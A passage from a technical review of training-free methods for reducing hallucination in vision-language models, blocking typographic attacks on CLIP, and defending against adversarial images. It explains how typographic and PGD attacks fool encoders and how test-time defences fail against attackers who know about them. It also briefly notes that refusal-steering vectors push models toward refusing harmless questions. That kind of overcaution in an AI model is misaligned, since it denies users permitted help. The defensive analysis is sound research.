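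The first token became specific to its prompt. A matching test using only its hidden state identified the right input out of 500 up to 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B and 68% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The token also received less attention afterwards. In Qwen3-VL, the freed attention went almost entirely to the question and instructions, while in the Gemma models most of it went to the picture.

Better access to the prompt had little effect on object hallucination. Under step-by-step prompting, it changed POPE accuracy from 84.9% to 85.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, from 88.1% to 89.3% on Qwen3-VL and from 85.1% to 84.7% on Gemma-3-12B. The rise on Qwen3-VL only returned the model to about the 89.2% it scored when answering directly.

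The results are better on two sets of harder questions, MMStar and M3CoT. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.9 points over step-by-step prompting in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The results are averaged over three runs and reported with standard deviations, which few papers in this area provide. In seven of the eight cases the gain was smaller than the baseline's standard deviation, so the consistency is more convincing than any single result. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues used a tenth of each benchmark to choose the layer and the rest to measure accuracy. They did not test open-ended captions.

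### Editing the weights

Developers can also build the correction into the model's weights once, which adds no computation when the model runs. Nullu finds directions in the hidden states that separate hallucinated captions from true ones, then uses a formula to remove those directions from the weights. This requires example pairs but no gradient training.

Suppose the unwanted direction is (0, 1) and a neuron's weights are (2, 1). For a hidden state of (1, 2), the neuron's response is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$. Projecting the unwanted direction out of the weights changes them to (2, 0), and the response falls to 2. For a hidden state of (1, 0), the response is 2 before and after the edit. Steering adds the same vector to both states, whereas this edit changes the neuron's response to a state only to the extent that the state contains the unwanted direction.

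The danger is that this direction also carries ordinary meaning. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, found that models edited with earlier methods became more repetitive and less coherent. Their own method, MPD, tries to prevent this in two ways. It first removes from the hallucinated states whatever they share with the true ones. It then edits only the weight vectors most similar to the remainder, $\tilde X$, using

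$$w \leftarrow \left(I - \tilde X^\top (\tilde X \tilde X^\top)^{-1} \tilde X\right) w$$

The formula printed for the first step doesn't match the text's description. It builds the projection from the left singular vectors of the matrix of true states, which describe patterns across the examples, but removing shared directions within the hidden state requires the right singular vectors. The paper also gives the two matrices in that formula different sizes, so the error may be in the notation rather than the method.

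MPD reportedly reduces hallucinations by 23.4% and keeps 97.4% of general ability, so there is a small loss despite the paper's title. The tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, which are all several years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how weight edits would affect a current model.

### Results on newer models

DMAS and REVIS report caption results for LLaVA-1.5 and newer models. The table gives these results as percentages, and where a paper states a limit on caption length, it is 512 tokens. The DMAS tests used 500 images and the REVIS tests used 100.

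| Method and model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| DMAS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 30.8 | 15.2 → 11.4 |
| DMAS, Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4 → 43.2 | 10.0 → 9.5 |
| DMAS, InternVL3 | 28.4 → 26.4 | 7.6 → 6.9 |
| REVIS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54 → 30 | 15.8 → 14.2 |
| REVIS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31 → 25 | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| REVIS, Qwen3-VL-8B | 45 → 43 | 9.1 → 7.9 |
| REVIS, InternVL3-8B | 29 → 24 | 8.4 → 7.9 |
| REVIS, InternVL3.5-8B | 30 → 23 | 9.1 → 5.7 |

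DMAS reduced the number of captions with hallucinations by 40% on LLaVA-1.5, but by only 9% on Qwen2.5-VL (21 fewer captions out of 500) and 7% on InternVL3 (10 fewer). It also helped the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B less, lowering CHAIR-S from 45.0% to 38.0%, so the model's age isn't the only factor.

For REVIS on Qwen3-VL, the difference is two captions out of 100. With a limit of 64 tokens, there is no difference. Neither paper reports confidence intervals or repeated runs. With 100 images, the standard error of each score is four to five points, so only the result on LLaVA-1.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce.

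CHAIR-S fell in every newer model, which is some evidence for the method. But Wu and colleagues seem to have chosen the strength using the same test on which they report results. On Qwen2.5-VL, six strengths between 1.0 and 2.0 gave CHAIR-S values of 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29. They report the 25, but the values rise and fall with no clear trend, so the differences may be mostly noise. The six values average just under 28, about three points below the unmodified model.

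Scores for unmodified models differ between papers by more than any of these methods changes them. Without intervention, Qwen2.5-VL scores 47.4% in the DMAS paper and 31% in the REVIS paper, and Bendre and colleagues measured 22.8% with greedy decoding. Differences in prompt and length limit probably explain most of this variation, so a reduction reported in one paper can't be compared with a baseline from another.

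REVIS barely changed POPE accuracy on InternVL3, which went from 90.5% to 90.2%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model having reached its ceiling. On Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.5%. The model recognised slightly more of the objects that were present and affirmed about as many absent ones as before, so the small improvement didn't come from a general shift towards answering "Yes".

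### How steering goes wrong

Steering too strongly makes a model's output lose detail and eventually become incoherent. When REVIS's raw vector was strong enough to make the model collapse, the model produced empty or endlessly repeated text, and CHAIR fell to zero because that text named no invented objects. Raising PTI's steering strength for both keys and values shortened its captions and lowered F1. DMAS's F1 on POPE rose with strength at first and then dropped steeply. In each case, the setting that best reduces hallucination is close to one that damages the model.

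Results are just as sensitive to the choice of layer. REVIS works on LLaVA-1.5 when applied in the second-to-last layer, but in the last layer, CHAIR-I rose to 47.8% and the MM-Vet score fell from 35.9 to 12.3. On Qwen2.5-VL, one of the five layers tested improved POPE accuracy and the other four lowered it.

A vector's effect also depends on the data used to build it. When Yin, Chen and colleagues rebuilt their vectors using only POPE's questions about whether an object is present, DMAS kept its scores on MME's existence and counting questions, but its colour score fell from 173.3 to 153.3, close to the unmodified model's 148.3. The amount of data mattered much less than its variety, since a quarter of the original examples worked nearly as well as all of them.

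Vectors may not transfer between models either. *Prefill-Time Intervention* swapped vectors between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat and claims that the vectors capture something general. With the swapped vectors, accuracy on the adversarial POPE questions rose by 1.2 points on Qwen-VL-Chat but by only 0.13 points, or four questions out of 3,000, on LLaVA-1.5.

Steering can also spoil answers that were already right. REVIS, which is meant to restore visual information, uses a threshold to prevent this. LLaVA-1.5 needed the threshold, because without it the model began a normal caption and then repeated the word "until" endlessly. On Qwen2.5-VL, removing the threshold made almost no difference. Even with the threshold, LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score fell from 35.9 to 33.5, nearly as much as with VTI. Its score on spatial questions rose from 26.9 to 34.7, but its recognition score fell from 41.9 to 36.1.

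SafeSteer and VLM-Guard use the same technique to steer a model towards refusing harmful requests. In the simplest version, a designer subtracts the hidden states for requests the model answers from those for requests it refuses, then adds the difference to the model's hidden states. A fixed refusal vector would also push the model towards refusing harmless questions, so a method needs some way to distinguish them from harmful requests. A lower rate of harmful answers is therefore informative only alongside the rate at which the model refuses ordinary questions.

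## Changing attention inside the vision encoder

In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA, classified the apple as an iPod. Misleading a model with a written word is called a typographic attack. In a vision-language model, this mistake can happen before the language model processes anything.

Three recent methods defend against typographic attacks by muting attention heads in the encoder. They work well when CLIP itself classifies the picture, but they add at most about two percentage points in full vision-language models. Muting the heads also removes much of the encoder's ability to read text. A fourth method edits the encoder to reduce object hallucination.

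### Where the word enters

CLIP computes one vector for the whole picture, compares it with a vector for each candidate label, such as "apple" and "iPod", and picks the closest label. The picture's vector comes from the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the image patches through attention. A word written in the picture can therefore change the classification only if some attention head carries information about it from the patches to the class token.

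In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where this happens. They printed wrong class names on pictures from ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories of objects and animals. At every layer of several CLIP encoders, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose steeply and passed 99% at the last layer. The increases came from the attention steps, which suggested that attention heads in the later layers were responsible.

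### Dyslexify step by step

The first step gives every head a score. Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches contained writing. For each head and photograph, they computed

$$T = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} a_t}{\sum_{t} a_t}$$

where $a_t$ is the attention that the class token gives to patch $t$. The attention it gives to itself doesn't count. If a head gives 60% to the class token, 30% to the text patches and 10% to the rest of the picture, its score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Most heads showed no preference for the text. In the smallest encoder, ViT-B, a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network.

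In the second step, Dyslexify chooses heads, starting with the highest-scoring one. It mutes each candidate together with the heads already chosen and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with and without misleading words. It skips a head if muting it doesn't improve accuracy on the pictures with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. This search uses no gradients, but it needs labelled pictures and many runs of the encoder. For ViT-L it took about six and a half hours on one H200 processor, although Hufe and colleagues say the search finds nearly the same heads with a much smaller sample.

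The last step sets the chosen heads' contributions to the class token to zero but keeps their contributions to the patch tokens. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 in percent.

| Encoder | Heads muted | Attacked, unmodified | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, text blurred | Clean, before → after Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
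| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

Muting the heads recovers 17 to 22 points on attacked pictures and lowers accuracy on clean ones by less than one point overall. The largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.7 points, when ViT-L identified types of aircraft. The gains carry over to three sets of real photographs with sticky notes, where ViT-L improved by 10 to 17 points. The search for these heads used only printed text in three common fonts, so this result suggests that they respond to writing in general.

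Hufe and colleagues also tested a medical model for skin lesions, built on ViT-L. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and muting brought it back up to 81.4%.

To check that these heads cause the error, they varied how much attention the class token gives to itself in the chosen heads. The more it gave to itself, the weaker the attack became, and the less it gave, the stronger. (One figure caption states the opposite, but it contradicts the paper's own formula.)

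The "text blurred" column shows a simple alternative, suggested by a reviewer, that finds the writing with a text detector and blurs it. Blurring beat Dyslexify on all five encoders and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires running a detector on every picture, while muting adds no running time and helps to explain the model. Both points are fair, but where running the detector is practical, blurring is the better defence, at least against plainly printed text like this.

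### Scoring what a head passes on

A head can attend to a patch without passing on anything about the writing there, so attention alone may pick the wrong heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, include the values in the score. They draw a random direction $u$ in the space of a head's output. Let $V_j$ be the component along $u$ of the value at patch $j$, and let $F$ be the same component of the head's whole output. If the attention score $s_j$ of that patch rises, $F$ changes at the rate

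$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(V_j - F)$$

With $a_j = 0.2$, $V_j = 3$ and $F = 1$, the rate is 0.4. A patch with the same attention but $V_j = 1$ has a rate of zero, because more attention to it would not change the output along $u$.

The method keeps only the positive rates and averages them separately over the text patches and the other patches. The score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages. Liu and colleagues repeat this for many random directions and take the mean score for each head. They search only the last fifth of the layers and select heads whose mean score is more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In the selected heads, the class token is then made to attend only to itself. The search needs 1,280 unlabelled pictures with added text and takes less than a minute per encoder.

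They theorize that a few random directions will happen to line up with a concept such as writing. But the score averages over all the directions, whether or not they line up. For random Gaussian directions, the average positive part of $a_j(V_j - F)$ is proportional to $a_j \lVert v_j - o \rVert$, where $v_j$ is the patch's value and $o$ is the head's output. So the method roughly measures attention multiplied by how much a patch's value differs from the head's output, and it could work without finding any direction that represents writing.

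*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, replaces the random directions with learned ones. It trains a sparse dictionary, a network that rewrites each head's output as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. The encoder stays frozen and the method needs no labels, but it isn't strictly training-free because the dictionary is trained with gradients on ImageNet pictures.

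The dictionary also makes possible a second score, the clarity score, which needs no added text. For each feature, it measures how similar the pictures that activate the feature most are to one another. The top pictures for a Siamese cat feature look alike, while those for a writing feature include product labels, watermarks and book covers, which have little else in common. Heads whose features are activated by unusually dissimilar pictures probably carry information about text.

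Typographic confusion can also corrupt this score, because the score relies on CLIP's own measure of similarity. When Liu and colleagues printed on the scoring pictures words from a set of only five, CLIP rated pictures with the same word as similar. On ViT-B, the correlation between the clarity ranking and the heads' measured effect on accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.17.

Another of their tests shows that the heads react to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. Ranking the heads by text attribution gave nearly the same order for scrambled letter shapes as for real words in ViT-B (correlation 0.98), and a similar order in ViT-H (0.79).

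### Comparison with a trained defence

Liu and colleagues claim in both papers to beat supervised defences, but they tested only one, Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023). It adds a learned token before the class names in CLIP's text prompt and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Neither paper includes a comparison with other trained defences, such as fine-tuning the encoder or learning a projection of its output.

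The tests covered five encoders (ViT-B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14 and bigG/14) from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT contain mostly sticky-note attacks. For the last column, an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards and similar text to ImageNet-100 pictures.

| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
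|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.5 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Concept localisation | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Clarity score, always on | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity score, triggered | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Learned text attribution, always on | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
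| Learned text attribution, triggered | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

On average, every muting method beats Defense-Prefix on attacked pictures. But with ViT-L/14, the size of encoder that LLaVA uses, Defense-Prefix beat concept localisation by 77.2% to 68.3% on Disentangling and by 71.8% to 68.9% on PAINT. Hufe and colleagues found a larger gap on Disentangling with ViT-L, where Defense-Prefix scored 82.8% and Dyslexify 60.6%, although Dyslexify scored higher on the other two sets. Disentangling and PAINT have fewer than 200 pictures each, so small differences on them mean little, but a gap of 22 points is too large to be chance.

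The scores on Disentangling are also not fully comparable. The percentages in the label-free paper imply that Defense-Prefix was tested on 180 pictures and the new method on only 160. The smaller set seems to be harder, since the unmodified encoders average 45.6% on it and 51.3% on the larger one. If so, the table slightly understates the label-free method's gain on Disentangling.

Training the dictionaries seems to have added nothing to the defence. The fairest comparison between the two papers is on RTA-100 and the generated text, the two attacked sets where their unmodified encoders scored the same. On these, learned text attribution reached 70.8% and 76.7%, slightly below the 71.7% and 77.0% from random directions. The clarity score does offer something new, because it finds the heads without adding text to pictures.

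Liu and colleagues also ran a sham comparison, which is missing for most attention edits. In each encoder, they muted 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each as large as the set chosen by the clarity score. On the generated text, muting random sets lowered accuracy on average in three of the five encoders, and the largest average gain in any encoder was 7.9 points. Muting the chosen heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. On ViT-bigG, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen one, but random muting also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points, depending on the encoder. These results are good evidence that it matters which heads are muted when CLIP classifies pictures by itself.

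The triggered versions mute a head only on pictures where its output is unusually large. They first record the average size and spread of each head's contribution to the class token on pictures without text, then mute a head when its contribution rises far enough above that average. With the clarity score, this cut the average accuracy loss on clean pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the attacked sets was 0.5 to 5.6 points lower than with always-on muting. The trigger helped most on ViT-bigG, where always-on muting had lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, although the abstract claims a loss of up to 1%. Liu and colleagues chose the trigger's threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked pictures, so the triggered version needs some labels.

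### Smaller gains in full vision-language models

Dyslexify changes only the class token, so written text can still reach the language model through the patch tokens in models like LLaVA, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test a full vision-language model.

For these models, Liu and colleagues set the chosen heads' outputs to zero for every token. They tested this on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text, divided into easy, medium and hard. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44.4% to 46.1% on Gemma3-4B. On the two InternVL3.5 models, it rose by 0.2 points or less. None of the seven models gained more than 1.7 points, though Liu and colleagues call the gains "substantial" in their abstract. Accuracy on pictures without misleading text changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

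The second paper's conclusions are more cautious. On the easy and medium questions, muting one random set of heads gave almost the same accuracy as muting the chosen ones. The results differed only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. In a further test, the gain on Qwen3-VL was small but far too consistent to be chance, while InternVL3.5 again showed no effect.

The likely reason for the smaller gains is that these models have no single bottleneck. When CLIP classifies a picture, all the image information passes through the class token, so muting a few heads can block most of the information about a word. A vision-language model receives hundreds of patch vectors, and those that cover the writing still contain its shape. Neither paper tested a trained defence on full vision-language models. Defense-Prefix wouldn't apply directly, because it changes the prompt for CLIP's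 text encoder, which these models don't use.

### What muting gives up

A local edit is well suited to countering typographic attacks because information about the written word reaches the class token late and through a few heads, while information about the object builds up across the whole network. Removing those heads therefore eliminates much more information about the word than about the object.

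The same heads also carry text that the user wants the model to read. Hufe and colleagues tested this by having CLIP pick the right word from a short list for each image in IIIT5K, a set of pictures of words. Dyslexify lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% on ViT-B and from 65.8% to 35.5% on ViT-L. The larger encoders lost 12 to 20 points. Hufe and colleagues conclude that their edited models are unsuitable for any task that benefits from reading.

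Liu and colleagues concede that their label-free defence also makes the model worse at reading legitimate text, but they leave measuring the loss to future work. The trigger keeps the defence from affecting pictures without text, but it doesn't solve this problem. The heads respond to any writing, so a street sign can set off the trigger just as a malicious sticker does.

In a model like LLaVA, the encoder also doesn't receive the user's question, so it processes a photograph of a medicine bottle the same way whether the user asks about the colour of the cap or the dose on the label. A developer could switch the muting on only for questions that don't require reading, but another part of the system would have to identify those questions. The edit is better suited to a fixed task such as classifying skin lesions, where writing in the picture is almost never useful.

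Liu and colleagues describe their method as a static defence against a static attack. It always targets the same heads, so an attacker might get past it with heavily warped or faint lettering, or with text that works through other heads. Hufe and colleagues say they couldn't test an attack designed against Dyslexify because typographic attacks don't allow optimisation with gradients. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions without needing gradients.

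### Neglected patches and object hallucination

*Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) changes the values of some patches in the encoder to reduce object hallucination. It leaves the attention weights unchanged.

They first measured how concentrated attention is in each layer by dividing the largest attention weight by the entropy of the weights. In all the encoders they studied, attention was spread out in the early layers, concentrated on a few patches in the middle layers, and spread out again in the later layers. They call the middle stretch the focus phase, which covers layers 11 to 17 of 24 in LLaVA-1.5's encoder and 17 to 26 of 32 in Qwen2.5-VL's.

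The method selects the quarter of the patches that received the least attention just before the focus phase. Throughout that phase, it replaces their values with the average value of all patches in the same layer and head. The selected patches keep their positions and attention weights but no longer contribute information of their own. For example, if a patch has an attention weight of 0.02 and a value of (6, −4), and the average value is (1, 1), its contribution to the head's output changes from (0.12, −0.08) to (0.02, 0.02).

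With greedy decoding on 500 COCO pictures, the results were:

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 → 30.8 | 13.3 → 9.6 | 74.2 → 74.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.0 → 32.2 | 11.8 → 9.9 | 75.3 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 → 29.8 | 7.6 → 6.9 | 75.5 → 75.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28.6 → 27.8 | 7.1 → 6.9 | 76.3 → 76.3 |

The improvement on LLaVA-1.5-7B is large, with almost no loss in F1. As with edits to the language model, the improvement is much smaller on newer models, where the changes in CHAIR-S are within the noise for 500 pictures. The effect on Qwen2.5-VL may still be real, since CHAIR-S fell at all five fractions of patches that Kim and colleagues tried, which ranged from 20% to 40%.

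The controls on LLaVA-1.5-7B are better than most. Replacing the values of a random quarter of the patches lowered CHAIR-S only to 39.6%, and replacing those of the most attended quarter lowered it to 42.4% but raised CHAIR-I to 18.1%. The choice of patches therefore matters, although random patches gave more than a third of the reduction in CHAIR-S that neglected patches did. In the early and late layers, choosing neglected patches had no significant advantage over choosing at random.

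Kim and colleagues also fed LLaVA its own earlier captions and measured how probable each object word was after the edit. The average log-probability fell by 0.156 for invented objects and 0.020 for real ones, which corresponds to drops in probability of about 14% and 2%. The average share of the language model's attention on the image rose from 8.9% to 14.7%. PAI forces a similar increase directly, so the two methods may partly work in the same way.

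The edit doesn't help with yes/no questions. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 fell from 87.4 to 86.4 on random questions and rose from 79.3 to 79.6 on adversarial ones. The 13B model got slightly worse on all three POPE subsets.

Because the edit is finished before the language model starts, it can run alongside methods that act later. Kim and colleagues combined it with four of them: VCD, PAI, OPERA, which penalises captions that rely too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and Devils, which edits attention in the language model's middle layers. CHAIR-I fell in every combination:

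| Method | Alone | With the encoder edit |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| VCD | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| PAI | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Devils | 7.9 | 5.9 |

If these runs used LLaVA-1.5-7B, as the controls did, the encoder edit alone reached 9.6%. Adding OPERA or VCD would then make the captions worse, and only the two attention edits, PAI and Devils, would improve them. Adding the encoder edit to any of these four methods also lowered F1 on POPE's popular questions, by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

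## Test-time defences against adversarial images and backdoors

The pixel changes in an adversarial image are usually invisible, unlike the words in a typographic attack. Several recent defences protect CLIP from such images without any training, and they beat fine-tuned encoders by a wide margin in their designers' tests.

Most of that margin depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. In the few tests where the attacker does know, these methods lose most of their robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images).

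### The attack and the trained defences

The standard attack, with a limit of ε per pixel, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the model's error depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the right label, $L$ the error, $\gamma$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the cut.

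Trained defences change the encoder $f_\theta$ so that this search finds less to exploit. TeCoA minimises the classification error on pictures attacked during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

PMG-AFT adds two penalty terms based on the original CLIP, which are meant to preserve accuracy on kinds of picture that were not in the training set. FARE needs no labels, because its target is the vector that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the clean picture:

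$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) fine-tuned CLIP in each of these ways on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories. They then compared the fine-tuned models with TTC, their training-free method, on 16 other datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent under ten-step PGD.

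| Method | Clean | Attacked, ε = 1/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 40.3 | 26.5 | 6.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 35.6 | – | 10.0 |
| PMG-AFT, trained at 1/255 | 42.3 | 28.8 | 7.0 |
| PMG-AFT, trained at 4/255 | 37.6 | – | 10.7 |
| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 1.5 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 46.2 | – | 3.7 |
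| Averaging over nine flipped and cropped copies | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| TTC, two steps | 59.8 | 39.2 | – |
| TTC, five steps | 56.0 | – | 20.6 |

TTC beats every trained defence on both clean and attacked images. At ε = 1/255, averaging CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image does too. Since this simple method beats adversarial training, the test may be too easy for defences that act at run time.

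Xing and colleagues' test is easier for test-time defences such as TTC because the attacker has the deployed model's weights but can't see what the user does to the image after the attack. The attacker therefore sees all of TeCoA's defence, which is in the weights, but sees only unmodified CLIP when attacking TTC.

### Attacking the picture a second time

Test-time counterattack (TTC) relies on what its designers call false stability. In their tests, adding a little random noise to an image moved CLIP's vector for it less if the image had been attacked than if it was clean.

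TTC therefore starts by adding random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 per pixel and measuring the relative shift:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the picture as clean and classifies it, with the noise still on it. If τ is lower, TTC looks for the perturbation that moves the vector as far as possible from its current position:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le 4/255} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

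TTC takes two gradient steps against weak attacks and five against strong ones, then averages the perturbations from all stages, giving later ones more weight. With two steps, the last perturbation gets 87% of the weight. CLIP then classifies the resulting image. CLIP's weights never change, but TTC has to compute gradients with respect to the pixels of every suspect image.

TTC assumes that the attacked vector lies in a small region of wrong answers and that almost any large move will take it out of that region. Its objective does not steer the vector towards the right answer.

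TTC lowers clean accuracy much more on some datasets than it does on average. On ImageNet, the standard set of 1,000 object categories, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. The choice of threshold matters as much as the number of steps. With two steps and weak attacks, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.4 increased average robust accuracy from 4.6% to 44.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.6% to 47.8%.

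TTC can also run on a fine-tuned encoder. It raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. These combinations did worse than TTC on unmodified CLIP, at least against an attacker who ignores TTC.

### Deciding when to intervene

False stability holds only for weak noise. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that the pattern reverses under strong noise. The vectors of attacked images then move much more than those of clean ones, and the gap is larger than the one TTC relies on. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise and with changes of colour and geometry, but it mostly disappeared in adversarially trained encoders.

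As a control, they added random noise of up to 48/255 to every picture, with no counterattack, and measured the average of clean and robust accuracy on eight datasets. Random noise alone reached 63.0%, against 65.7% for TTC. Applying the noise only to pictures whose vectors moved a lot raised its score to 66.6%, slightly better than TTC with its original rule. TTC with the new rule reached 71.4%, so the counterattack helps, but the choice of which pictures to change matters about as much.

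MAC is a counterattack with a better rule for when to act. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, start with two views of the picture: the original and a randomly altered copy, rotated by up to 5° and slightly shifted and rescaled, sometimes with blur, noise or a change of colour. MAC runs TTC's search on both views, with four steps and a limit of 8/255. It then alters each view again in the same random way and measures how far its vector moves, $d$. The counterattack on that view is multiplied by

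$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d - 0.7}{0.01}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Finally, MAC averages the label scores of the two views.

MAC's soft weighting is close to a switch, because the weight rises from 12% at $d$ = 0.68 to 88% at $d$ = 0.72. MAC acts when the vector moves a lot, which is the opposite of TTC's rule.

On ten datasets, under PGD with 100 steps and ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 45.2% with MAC and 6.8% with TTC. Almost all of this gap comes from the rule. When Kim and Um put TTC's noise measurement into MAC, robust accuracy fell by 37.7 points, to about TTC's level. MAC also depends heavily on the small rotations and shifts. Removing them reduced its robust accuracy to 6.0%, whereas removing the blur, noise or colour changes reduced it by less than three points each.

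On the nine datasets that both papers used, TTC averaged 16.7% in its designers' test with ten attack steps and 6.8% in Kim and Um's with 100. The reason for the drop isn't clear, because the number of counterattack steps may also have differed. Kim and Um used default settings, while TTC's designers switched to five steps for strong attacks.

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) also ran 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255, on nine datasets, and measured 31.3% for TTC. MAC scored 48.6% in that test and 45.2% in the other, so easier datasets are unlikely to explain the whole difference in TTC's scores. TTC's score seems to depend more on its configuration than on the length of the attack.

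### Correcting the vector

The search for a counterattack is unnecessary if a defence can correct CLIP's output vector directly. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, make five copies of the picture: one mirrored, and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction. ATAC computes the vector of each copy and the shift from the original vector $f_x$ to each of them. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to their mean above 0.85, ATAC treats the picture as attacked. It then moves the vector along the mean shift, seven times as far as the copies moved:

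$$f^* = f_x + 7(\bar f - f_x) = 7\bar f - 6 f_x$$

where $\bar f$ is the average vector of the copies. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the vector away from the copies. That contradicts the paper's explanation, so it is probably a slip.)

This is nearly the same calculation as contrastive decoding. Each label's new score is proportional to seven times its average score on the copies minus six times its score on the attacked picture. Suppose the attacked picture shows a cat and scores 0.20 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", while the copies average 0.22 and 0.24. The copies alone would still give "dog". After the correction, "cat" has $7 \times 0.22 - 6 \times 0.20 = 0.34$ and "dog" has $7 \times 0.24 - 6 \times 0.25 = 0.18$.

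ReACT-CLIP also moves the vector towards and past an average, but adjusts the correction to each picture. It adds weak noise and then stronger noise, and measures how far the vector moves each time. The relative increase,

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}$$

grows with the strength of the attack. ReACT-CLIP converts it into a noise level, $0.03 + 0.042\,r$, and averages the vectors of ten copies of the picture with that much noise. If $r$ is 1, the noise level is 0.072; if $r$ is 3, it is 0.156. The new vector is twice this average minus the original vector.

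ReACT-CLIP also measures how much CLIP's label probabilities change when the picture is slightly altered. It adds this number to $r$ and applies the correction only if the sum reaches 0.7. Among clean pictures that CLIP already classified correctly, this rule left 95% untouched, compared with 74% for a rule based on $r$ alone.

Adapting the noise level helps most against strong attacks. With the same rule for intervening, robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 46.9% with a fixed level and 61.8% with an adapted one, while at ε = 16/255 it was 10.6% and 60.5%. The two constants in the formula were calibrated on attacked images from Caltech256, which is also one of the 12 test datasets.

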